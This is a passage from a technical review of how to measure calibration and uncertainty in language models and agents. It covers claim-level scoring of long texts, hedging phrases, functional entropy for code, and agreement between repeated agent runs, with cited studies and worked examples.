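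Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, controlled more variables. They trained three versions of one Qwen model on the same pool of mathematics problems and measured how concentrated each version's next-token probabilities were before it began to reason. They tested whether this predicted which problems the majority answer would get right. The average AUROC was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.320 after reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement-learning version tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail.

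This fits the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a model less able to predict its own answer at the start, but the evidence is indirect. The probability distribution for the first token may be concentrated only because the model opens all its solutions in the same way. The same model's confidence over its finished solutions was useful, since voting among only the most confident tenth raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.

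### Evidence that agreement survives reasoning

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that the share of samples that agreed with an answer remained well aligned with accuracy, while stated confidence and P(True) did not. This finding seems to contradict the result on chains of thought. They tested post-trained and reasoning models on science and mathematics questions, with ten samples per prompt, and the reasoning models' replies averaged more than 4,000 tokens on the hardest sets.

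Much of the conflict may come from how they measured alignment. Their main figure is the correlation between confidence and success rate across bins, and a model that is overconfident by 30 points in every bin has a perfect correlation of 1. On the multiple-choice sets, the models judged each option separately as right or wrong, so there were only two classes, and rejecting an obviously wrong option counted as a success. Arithmetic questions are a closer comparison because they allow any number as an answer, but a model could be as underconfident on them as Nakkiran and colleagues found on GSM8K and still show a high correlation.

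*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also finds that agreement rises with accuracy across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but states that agreement "is not a correctness probability". So for reasoning models, there is a much stronger case for using agreement to decide which answers to trust more than for treating 0.7 agreement as a 70% chance of being correct.

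### Restoring honest shares

The easiest way to correct the shares is to change the sampling temperature. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1, the first has 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2. The good results for base models therefore hold only for a temperature of 1, and a tester with labelled questions can look for the temperature that makes another model's shares most accurate. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling* recommends this as a simple and effective method. Changing the temperature can't help much if a model's sampled answers agree just as often on the questions it gets wrong as on those it gets right.

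Another option is to change the reward. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, draw eight answers to each training question and add a second reward to the usual one for correctness. This second reward is higher for a right answer when more of the other seven agree with it, and higher for a wrong answer when fewer do. If three of the eight are the same wrong answer, each agrees with two of the other seven and earns 5/7, or 0.71. If all three were different, each would earn 1.

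They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that and three other question sets.

| Model | Average ECE before training | After training on correctness alone | After training with both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

AUROC also improved by 6 to 9 points over the original models. But the confidence score used for these figures is e^(−semantic entropy), which is never higher than the top answer's share and usually lower. When nine of ten sampled answers agree, it is 0.72 instead of 0.9. A model with perfectly honest shares would often look underconfident by this measure, so the table doesn't show whether the shares themselves became honest.

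The added reward doesn't favour honest shares either. In the earlier example, where the two answers have chances of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected reward for agreement is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), where s is the share of samples that give the first answer. This is highest when s is 1, rather than the honest 0.7. The better calibration is therefore an experimental finding about these models and questions, and may not carry over to others.

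### What this implies for agents

None of these experiments tested agents, so what follows is inference. An agent is post-trained, usually with rewards, and it reasons at length before and between its actions. Its result also depends on files and test output it hasn't seen yet. At the start of the web-shop task, a coding agent can hardly predict its final patch, so the condition that explains calibration in base models almost certainly doesn't hold.

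If seven of ten runs end in equivalent patches, the theory therefore doesn't justify reading this as a 70% chance that the patch is right. The true rate could be higher, as with the base models' chains of thought, if runs fail in many different ways. It could be lower if the runs make the same mistake, such as misreading the bug report. A tester can only tell which is true from outcome labels on similar tasks, and needs new labels after each round of post-training.

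## Long answers that make many claims

Suppose a model writes a report with forty claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is right is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. A reader who knows only the 13% might throw away a report in which 38 claims are true, and wouldn't know which two to check. Researchers therefore mostly measure confidence in long texts claim by claim.

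The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the text into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own.
2. Give each claim a confidence.
3. Label each claim right or wrong.
4. Compute the ECE, Brier score or AUROC over the claims.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested many versions of this procedure. Five models wrote 500 biographies and 400 texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. A language model split each text into about 25 claims. The researchers checked 410 claims by hand. One misstated the text, 13 needed their context to make sense, and the language model had missed three others.

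The labels are less certain than the splitting of answers into claims. A language model labeled each claim by comparing it with a Wikipedia article, and a second model gave the same label for 89% to 92% of a sample of claims. For whole sentences, which can be partly right, the labels matched only 82% to 85% of the time.

### One paragraph, split four ways

In an invented example, a model writes a short biography: "Marta Lind was a Swedish chemist. She was born in Uppsala in 1921. She patented a water filter." Every claim is true except the year of birth. A tester has the model write ten more biographies from the same prompt and counts how many support each claim.

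| Claim | Texts that support it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lind was Swedish | 10 | Right |
| Lind was a chemist | 9 | Right |
| Lind was born in Uppsala | 7 | Right |
| Lind was born in 1921 | 4 | Wrong |
| Lind patented a water filter | 6 | Right |

The tester could also score whole sentences, counting a text as support only if it contains everything in the sentence. The three sentences are then supported by 9, 4 and 6 of the ten texts. Two texts support the entire paragraph. She could also split the claims more finely and add that Lind was a woman and that she was a scientist, both of which all ten texts support.

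| Split | Units | Share right | Mean confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Sentences | 3 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.110 |
| Claims | 5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.084 |
| Claims and two trivial ones | 7 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.060 |

The same paragraph is 0% correct when scored as a whole but can be 86% correct when split into smaller units. The model looks overconfident by 20 points on the whole paragraph and slightly underconfident on the smaller units. Scoring the whole paragraph gives the best Brier score but the least information, because it is easy to predict that a paragraph will contain some mistake.

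The effect is just as visible in real texts. In the biographies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, 72% of the claims were right, but only 46% of the sentences were. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both split the text in the same way.

### How to get a confidence for each claim

The count in the example is the simplest method. In practice, an entailment model estimates the probability that each resampled text implies the claim, and the tester averages these probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. One links each claim to the texts that imply it and scores the claim by how central it is in the resulting network. Another uses the confidence the model gives when prompted to rate the claim. The third turns the claim into a question and checks whether the model's answers are consistent.

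| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, other topics | ECE, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in resampled texts | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Centrality in the network | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.09–0.23 |
| Consistent answers to a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 |

The ranges cover the five models. The network did about as well as simple support but needs roughly three times as many calls to a language model, so Bouchard and colleagues recommend simple support. Five resampled texts were nearly as good as ten. The question method works less well because many questions have several right answers. A model asked for Katherine Ryan's profession could correctly answer comedian, writer or actor, and the method would count these different answers as doubt.

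A resampled text can contradict a claim or just not mention it. Suppose that of the six texts that don't support 1921, one gives another year and five give none. Support is 4/10 if the five omissions count against the claim and 4/5 if the tester ignores them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, found that ignoring omissions works much worse. For biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it raised the ECE from 0.10 to 0.37 and lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.64. This is probably because other texts seldom mention an invented detail, so they seldom contradict it.

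If answers that don't mention a claim count as not supporting it, support partly measures how often the model mentions a fact, and a true but obscure detail will look doubtful. Zhang and colleagues found that average support was lowest in the middle of texts, where the models gave specific details, and higher at the beginning and end, where they made general remarks.

They also asked models to rate each claim from 0 to 10. On two broader sets of questions, the Llama model's ratings had a lower ECE than support did (0.04 and 0.05, against 0.09 and 0.11), but also a lower AUROC. Combining the two worked best, with an ECE between 0.03 and 0.04 and an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88 on all three sets, although they used labelled data to tune the weights. Their formula takes a weighted average and subtracts a small multiple of the squared disagreement, so a claim with conflicting scores gets less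 confidence.

Ratings also improved with model size. On biographies, their ECE fell from 0.27 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.11 for the 70-billion one, while support's ECE stayed at 0.10. Support's advantage in calibration may therefore be smaller for current models, which are much stronger than the ones tested.

### A score for the whole text

A tester can average a model's confidence across the claims in a text and compare that average with the share of claims that are right. Zhang and colleagues found that models looked better calibrated this way than when each claim was scored separately. Averaging alone can produce this effect, because overconfidence in some claims cancels underconfidence in others. Good calibration for whole texts therefore does little to help a reader decide which claims to check.

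Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, propose a graded alternative in which an evaluator rates the whole answer on a scale such as 0 to 5. Both the rating and the model's confidence are probability distributions over the levels, so they can distinguish an answer that is certainly worth 4 from one that has an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 0. Rating the whole answer also suits qualities such as coherence that don't belong to any single claim, but it doesn't locate the errors.

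Precision (the share of a text's claims that are right) and calibration don't measure what the text left out. When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, precision rose from 72% to about 90%. In the Lind example, suppose a good biography needs eight facts, including the four that the paragraph gets right. Deleting the year raises precision from 0.80 to 1 and leaves recall (the share of the needed facts that the text contains) at 4/8. Also deleting the water filter keeps precision at 1 but lowers recall to 3/8.

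To count omissions, the tester needs a list of what the text should contain. A missing claim has no confidence to score, so she also needs a separate forecast, such as the probability that the report covers every item on the list. Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtering out claims also makes a text sound more certain, so their software keeps the deleted claims and their scores available.

### Who decides what "probably" means

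Writers often express their confidence in words, so a tester has to decide what probability those words mean. Suppose a model writes "probably" before 100 claims and 65 are true. The model is perfectly calibrated if the tester takes "probably" to mean 65%, but overconfident by 10 points if the tester takes it to mean 75%.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of scoring a long text by the forecasts that readers make from it. Someone reads the text and later assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

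The definition can also be used to train a model. Band and colleagues first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on each topic. A second model condensed them into one paragraph that expressed how often each claim had appeared, and Llama was trained to write such paragraphs. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the logarithmic score of a simulated reader's forecast as the reward. Because that score is strictly proper, the average reward is highest when the text leads the reader to the true probabilities.

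Human and simulated readers, told to ignore what they already knew, made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's answers than from those of a version trained only to be correct, with similar or better accuracy. The model's calibration was comparable to that of methods using GPT-4, which was far more accurate. The training questions were trivia, but the model also hedged usefully in biographies. In one, it gave 75% confidence that a racing engineer had been chief designer for certain teams and described his birthplace as uncertain, either Ireland or Scotland.

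Scoring forecasts removes the need to split the text into claims, and it penalises an omission if one of the questions is about the missing fact. However, the result depends on which questions the tester asks. For the biographies, Band and colleagues went back to scoring claims. The model given only the first stage of training was more accurate than the version trained for correctness, which they attribute to its tendency to make vaguer claims.

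Later work examined whether hedges match a model's own uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares each assertion with other texts sampled from the model, then chooses a hedge using published averages of how people interpret hedging phrases. If a model repeats the same misconception in every sample, stating it without a hedge would match the model's uncertainty but mislead readers.

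Using a language model as the reader can also bias the result. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gave 11 expressions to 19 models. The models mostly ranked them in the same order as people do but tended to assign them higher probabilities, so a simulated reader may find more overconfidence than a human would. The hedges that models write themselves can also be out of order. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), GPT-4o's "almost certain" had a mean probability of 0.68 on science questions, and its "I think" had 0.71.

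When a model has not been specially trained or asked for its confidence, its hedges are a weak signal of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

### Long tasks with exactly one right answer

Amit and colleagues avoided the splitting and labelling problems in their benchmark, SALT. A program generates tasks whose long answers have exactly one correct form, so the labels contain no noise to push AUROC towards 0.5. The six main tasks are matrix multiplication, the Kronecker product (another matrix operation), predicting a program's output, logical deduction, translating DNA into its complementary strand, and listing all the words of one kind in a passage. They contain 1,748 problems with 54,797 small units, such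 as one number in a matrix. Amit and colleagues tested 55 models.

A unit counts as right only if it matches the correct unit at the same position, so one omitted DNA letter can make most of the later letters count as wrong. Aligning the sequences first raised the scores, especially in logical deduction, but Amit and colleagues kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is still an error.

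In one comparison, confidence scores based on token probabilities were significantly better than P(True) and stated confidence at both calibration and ranking. This result may not carry over to ordinary prose, where a low token probability may reflect doubt only about the wording.

Even the better scores were poor at locating errors within an answer. For many models, the AUROC among the units of one answer was between 0.45 and 0.70. An AUROC over a whole dataset may not show this weakness. Suppose a model writes 100 claims about famous people, 90 of them right, and 100 about obscure people, 50 of them right. If it gives every claim in the first group 0.9 and every claim in the second 0.5, the AUROC over all 200 is 0.74, about what the best methods achieved on biographies, but the AUROC within any one biography is 0.50. A tester who wants to help readers find errors should therefore also compute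 the AUROC separately for each text.

Rankings were better for whole lines, such as a matrix row, than for single units. Bouchard and colleagues found the reverse in prose, where claims were easier to rank than sentences. The units are too different to compare directly, so testers should check units of the size their readers will use.

The calibration of the average token probability also worsened over the course of an answer, with its ECE rising from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end. Replacing each score with the success rate of items with similar scores in labelled data greatly reduced the ECE overall, but made the ranking worse.

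Models trained to reason got far more units right than otherwise identical models and had a lower ECE, but their confidence separated right units from wrong ones less well. In a statistical analysis, the higher accuracy accounted for the whole improvement in ECE.

Errors also make later errors more likely. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. To test whether the earlier errors were a cause, Amit and colleagues edited the models' partial DNA answers and had the models continue from them. Inserting errors lowered the chance that the next unit was right, and correcting errors raised it by a smaller amount. A hundred claims from one text can therefore provide much less information than a hundred from different texts, so a tester should calculate error bars by resampling whole texts.

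### Research agents that write reports

A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. According to *DualStake* (2026), the calibration of such agents has received relatively little attention. Yuan, Wang and Lei (*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, 2026) built one that attaches confidence scores to the claims in its reports. Their agent breaks a topic into smaller questions, and the model that answers them also outputs a confidence score, which it updates as it searches and reads.

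On a set of difficult search questions, the agent's normalised ECE was 0.34, which is still a large error and only slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36 and GPT-4o's 0.39. Yuan and colleagues measured ECE on answers to separate questions, so the result doesn't show whether the confidence scores in a finished report are calibrated. A different model, GPT-4o, writes the report, and it could overstate an answer or combine two answers wrongly.

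They also describe the confidence as a measure of how well the evidence supports a conclusion, rather than the probability that the final answer is correct. The two can differ, because an agent may accurately report what a mistaken web page says. To test the confidence scores in a report with citations, a tester would need to label whether each claim is supported by its cited source and whether it is true.

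## Programs, tool calls and whole runs: the same if they have the same effect

Agents mostly produce actions, and comparing actions by the meaning of their text can separate those with the same effect or group those with different effects. For example, two patches may fix the same crash with completely different code, while two calls to a booking tool may differ only in the flight number, 453 or 435, and put the customer on different planes.

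Entailment models, a common tool for grouping short answers, work poorly on such texts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compared two ways of grouping a model's sampled tool calls before computing their semantic entropy. The AUROC was 0.60 when an entailment model grouped the calls and 0.75 when only identical calls were grouped together. The test covered one small model and one collection of tasks, but the reason for the gap is general. Exact matching separates two calls that differ by a single digit, while an entailment model may group them together. However, exact matching also separates calls that differ only in the order of their arguments.

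A better rule is to compare actions by their effects. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every permitted input. Two tool calls are equivalent if they return the same information and leave the same lasting changes, and two runs are equivalent if they have the same net result for the user. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so all practical rules are approximations.

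### Three functions with two behaviours

Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for delivery, and orders over 50 euros ship free. A model writes three functions to calculate the charge.

| Function | Code | Charge for 20 | Charge for 50 | Charge for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `return 0 if total > 50 else 5` | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | `if total <= 50: return 5`, then `return 0` | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | `return 0 if total >= 50 else 5` | 5 | 0 | 0 |

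A and B look different but always return the same charge, while C differs from A by only one character and returns a different charge for an order of exactly 50 euros. If a tester runs all three on these inputs and groups the functions with identical outputs, A and B form one group and C another, for an entropy of 0.64. She doesn't need to know the right charge, because she compares the functions only with one another. But she needs suitable inputs, because with 20 and 80 alone, all three functions would fall into one group and the entropy would be 0.

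Symbolic execution removes the need to choose inputs. It runs each function on an unknown total t and records which conditions lead to which result. A returns 0 if t > 50, and C returns 0 if t ≥ 50. A solver then searches for a value of t where A and C give different results, and finds 50. No such value exists for A and B, so they return the same result for every total.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) groups programs this way, following each program only to a fixed depth. In one example, a function must count the passengers over 60 from strings that contain a phone number, an age and a seat. Three programs by GPT-3.5 were all correct and formed one group. Three by an older model, CodeGen, each read the age from a different part of the phone number, so they formed three groups.

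The formula they print has the same flaw as the original formula for semantic entropy, because it sums −ln p(C) without weighting each group by its probability. After rescaling, CodeGen's three programs had probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The printed formula gives an uncertainty of 17.0, but the ordinary entropy is 0.005, which would make the model look almost certain. Programs of a couple of hundred tokens can easily have such lopsided probabilities. Sharma and David also tried giving every sample the same weight, which worked about as well and would make the ordinary entropy 1.10.

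Running the programs seems to work better than symbolic execution, although symbolic execution is more thorough in principle. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, tested five ways of comparing programs on programming-contest problems. Entropy tracked correctness most closely when they grouped programs by their outputs on generated test inputs. Entailment models, text embeddings and symbolic execution generally did much worse. The symbolic tool often reached its 30-second limit on complex programs and then counted them as equivalent. Unless someone specified the permitted inputs, it could also explore impossible ones, such as an array with a negative length.

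### Functional entropy in three languages

A tester can't always run a program, since it may need a private database or software the tester doesn't have. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, instead have a language model read two programs and judge whether they would give the same outputs. They group the programs judged to be equivalent, and functional entropy is the entropy across those groups.

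Five models from OpenAI and Google answered 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For each problem, the researchers sampled one answer at a temperature of 0 and ten more at a temperature of 1. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Method | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
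| Entropy with entailment groups | 0.50–0.53, and 0.74 for one model | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Uncertainty at the least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |

On more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, the entailment model put all eleven programs into one group. The entropy was then zero whether the answer was right or wrong, which is why the second row is close to chance. Functional entropy and two close variants gave the best AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Five samples did almost as well as ten.

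The Java results are weak for every method. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid structure leaves less variety among the samples. Another possible cause is that the Java tests label many correct programs as wrong, which would pull every AUROC in that column towards 0.5. The five models' pass rates ranged from only 48% to 57% on the Java problems, which are basic exercises, but from 51% to 91% on the harder Python problems.

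To check the judge, the researchers ran some of the Python and SQL programs. In 93% to 97% of the groups with more than one member, all the programs gave the same results. The judge's more common error was splitting programs that belonged together. Among programs with identical outputs, it put 10% to 18% of the Python ones and up to 45% of the SQL ones outside their main group.

Functional entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.15 on Python and 0.16 to 0.22 on Java. The Python figures are good for a score that nobody had fitted to outcomes, though a rescaled entropy is still not a probability.

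### How far apart the groups are

Entropy treats a disagreement about one rare input like a disagreement about every input. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also count how far apart the groups are. They run ten programs on ten inputs and group them by their outputs. The distance d between two groups is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, with partial penalties when both programs crash. Their better measure compares every other group with the one that contains the program shown to the user:

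uncertainty = the sum of p(C) × d(C, the shown program's group) over all other groups C

Suppose seven of ten delivery functions behave like A and three like C, and one of the ten inputs is an order of exactly 50 euros. The distance between A and C is 0.1, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the three functions instead always charge 5 euros, and half the inputs are over 50 euros, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The entropy is 0.61 in both cases.

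On LiveCodeBench, the contest problems that Bouchard and colleagues used for Python, this measure had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 for four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Three rival methods scored between 0.53 and 0.74, but none was plain entropy over the same groups, so the comparison doesn't show how much the distances contribute. One rival, semantic entropy with a language model doing the grouping, scored 0.61 for GPT-4o mini, while functional entropy scored 0.86 for the same model and benchmark. The two studies used different sampling temperatures, but asking the judge about behaviour rather than meaning may explain much of the difference.

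A function can be a small distance from the correct one and still fail a test. If seven functions behave like C and three like A, the uncertainty is again 0.03, but the function shown to the user would give the wrong result at 50 euros. The measure therefore suits partial-credit grading better than strict pass-or-fail grading.

The choice of inputs mattered less than the delivery example might suggest. In a test on 50 problems, using up to 1,000 inputs instead of ten did not measurably improve results. He and colleagues normally made their inputs by altering the benchmark's test cases. When they generated inputs without seeing those cases, the AUROC for GPT-4o mini fell from 0.84 to 0.79. On BigCodeBench, whose larger tasks often allow many valid outputs, they grouped programs by which parts of the specification each program satisfied, and the AUROC was only 0.67.

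### Programs that agree and are wrong

When a task has one right output for each input and two sampled programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. The error rate must therefore be at least half the rate at which two random samples disagree. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) develops a formal lower bound of this kind and reports that disagreement alone detected two-thirds of wrong programs without false alarms. Agreement does not give an upper bound on the error rate, because all the samples can contain the same bug.

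Wrong programs often behaved identically in tests by Wei and colleagues on two small models. They drew six programs per problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six behaved identically in 31% of these problems for one model and 49% for the other. When they drew three programs from each model instead, the share fell to 6%, because the two models seldom made the same mistake. Mixing models also helped them decide which programs to accept. With a threshold that let through 5% of wrong programs, they kept 40% of the right ones using one of the models alone and 72% using the mixture.

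### Comparing whole runs

A tester can't compare two runs by giving them identical inputs, because each run gets its own replies from tools and users. Bouchard and Chauhan compare what the agent did and where it ended up. They first reduce each action to its type, which is either the name of the tool or "message to the user". Their main measures are:

- First-action agreement is 1 if both runs begin with the same type of action, and 0 otherwise.
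- Action-set agreement is the number of action types that both runs use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses.
- Action-order agreement counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1.
- Judged-outcome agreement is 1 if a language model finds that both runs reached the same result, and 0 otherwise.

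In an invented example, a customer wants a later flight home. In the original run, the agent sends a message, looks up the booking, searches flights, changes the booking to flight 453 and sends another message. In run B, it takes the same steps but chooses flight 435. In run C, it looks up the customer, looks up the booking, searches flights twice, checks the fees, changes the booking to flight 453 and sends a message.

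| Agreement with the original run | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 0 |
| Action set | 1 | 0.67 |
| Action order | 1 | 0.57 |
| Judged outcome | 0 | 1 |

Run C and the original run share four of six action types, so their action-set agreement is 4/6. Turning the original sequence into Run C's seven actions takes one substitution and two insertions, so their action-order agreement is 1 − 3/7.

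The action measures rank the two runs in the wrong order because they ignore the arguments of each call. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates agreement on the sequence of tools from agreement on the arguments, and predicts that agents will be much more consistent in their choice of tools than in their arguments. If so, measuring agreement only on tool names will make agents look more certain than they are.

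### Five models on four sets of tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan tested these measures against token probabilities and the agents' own assessments. The five models were GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (200 tasks) and from the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench (278 tasks). Each model attempted every task once at a temperature of 0 and three more times at 0.7. The researchers measured how well each score predicted whether the run at temperature 0 succeeded.

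| Family of scores | Extra runs per task | Extra model calls per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on actions | 3 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement on final messages | 3 | 6 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Judged-outcome agreement | 3 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

These means favor families with more measures, because the researchers picked each family's best score after seeing the results for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. They could choose from twelve token-probability measures, four action measures and two self-assessment measures, but only one measure of judged-outcome agreement. Averaged on their own, action-set agreement scores about 0.66 and P(True) about 0.64, both below the 0.686 for judged outcomes. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty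 in a typical individual result, about 0.10 either way, so the study doesn't establish a clear winner.

Token probabilities were the least dependable. There were twelve scores, from three ways of scoring one action and four ways of combining the actions (the first, the last, the lowest or the mean). Of the 240 AUROC values, 91 were below 0.5. Most of these could be noise, since only 21 had 95% intervals entirely below 0.5. But chance would produce only about six such intervals if no score carried any information, so some scores probably did tend to be higher for runs that failed. Fifteen of the 21 came from the telecom tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on those tasks, the mean action probability had an AUROC of 0.73, while the first action's probability had an AUROC of 0.23. A tester who chose the method using another dataset could easily end up trusting the runs that fail.

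To assess itself, each model read the transcript of its own run up to the last action and judged whether the task had succeeded, using either P(True) or a stated confidence. This worked well on the function-calling tasks, where P(True) had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. On the airline tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Success rates don't explain the difference. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) had an AUROC of 0.36 for the first and 0.66 for the second.

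None of these scores was reliable as a probability. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the ECE was 0.23 for judged-outcome agreement and 0.31 for P(True). With three extra runs, agreement can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is coarse for a probability.

A very cheap method, counting the agent's turns and treating shorter runs as more likely to succeed, came close to the best methods, with a mean AUROC of 0.66 over the 15 combinations from τ²-bench. Judged-outcome agreement averaged 0.68 on the same tasks but needed three more runs per task. The judge added only $0.002 per task, so nearly all the cost came from the runs. Mean AUROC was still rising with the number of runs, from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three, so more runs might widen the lead over turn counting. The extra runs, like restarts from a saved state, also need an environment that can be reset.

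The simulated customer's replies can also differ between repeated runs, so disagreement may come from the customer as well as the agent. As a check, Bouchard and Chauhan held the airline conversations fixed and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action at each point. The best AUROC was 0.59. This is weak evidence because only 12 of the 50 tasks succeeded, but it fits the idea that much of the useful signal appears only when the conversations continue after the different actions.

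### When failures agree

The outcome judge, Gemini Flash-Lite, received two transcripts but not the customer's hidden instructions or the success label. Its prompt told it to compare net effects and ignore extra searches, retries, the order of steps and any changes the agent later reversed. The researchers checked its verdicts against the final databases for 1,365 pairs of airline and retail runs. 88% of the pairs it labelled equivalent were equivalent (its precision), and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs (its recall). A larger judge agreed with it on 91% of the airline pairs.

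Those figures exclude pairs in which both runs failed to reach the correct database state, because the database check couldn't show whether they had failed in the same way. Such pairs are common when an agent is weak. GPT-4o mini completed 11% of the telecom tasks, and the AUROC of judged-outcome agreement fell to 0.34 on those tasks. That AUROC is imprecise because it is based on 12 successes.

Agreement between runs can predict success worse than chance, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent gives up in the same way every time on 80 of 100 tasks. On the other 20 it succeeds half the time, and when it fails, it always fails in the same way. On the 80 hopeless tasks, all three extra runs match the original, so agreement is 1. A successful run on one of the other 20 matches half of the extra runs on average, and matches all three only one time in eight. The AUROC is 0.11, because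 about seven in eight successes have lower agreement than the failures on the hopeless tasks.

The real agents' failures were more varied than that. Over all the τ²-bench tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% where both failed and 22% where only one succeeded. Averaged by task, agreement was 0.96 on tasks that a model solved in all four runs, and 0.40 both on tasks it solved in some runs and on tasks it never solved. Agreement therefore identified the tasks that an agent could do reliably, but didn't separate the ones it sometimes solved from the ones it never solved, so it is of little use for an agent with few reliable tasks.

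Training can make this problem worse. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports that using a measure of consistency as a training reward made agents' behaviour less variable. If such a reward also makes an agent repeat its failures, agreement between runs will no longer help a tester spot them.

### When successes differ

Measuring agreement on actions has the opposite fault, because a harmless choice of method counts as doubt. When both runs succeeded on τ²-bench, agreement on the order of their actions averaged only 0.74, although the judge found the same outcome 95% of the time. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to vary its steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models each attempted 100 tasks ten times, and tasks with more steps produced more distinct sequences of actions. Length alone may therefore explain part of any link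 between varied actions and failure.

In that study, early differences between runs were especially poor predictors of whether the majority answer was right. Agreement on the second action had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for agreement on the final answers. First-action agreement also stayed near chance on τ²-bench, where nearly every run opens with a message to the customer.

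Variety can be harmful, though. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that after an agent took a step off the usual path for a task, its next step was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. The paper attributes many failures of otherwise capable agents to this drift. To separate harmless variety from drift, a tester can take labelled runs of similar length on the same task and compare the success rate of those that follow the usual path with that of those that leave it.

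## Asking an agent for its chance of success

Measuring agreement takes several runs of the same task. Asking for a forecast takes one extra reply, and it works even when the tester can't repeat the run. She has to choose when to ask, whether to ask the working agent or a separate reviewer, and how to word the question. For the crash in the web shop, she might use any of these:

| When | Question | Event |
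|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | What is the chance that an agent like you will fix this crash within 30 steps? | A fresh run succeeds |
| After step 12 | Given the work so far, what is the chance that all the hidden tests will pass at the end? | This run succeeds |
| After the last step | What is the chance that this patch passes all the hidden tests? | The patch is right |
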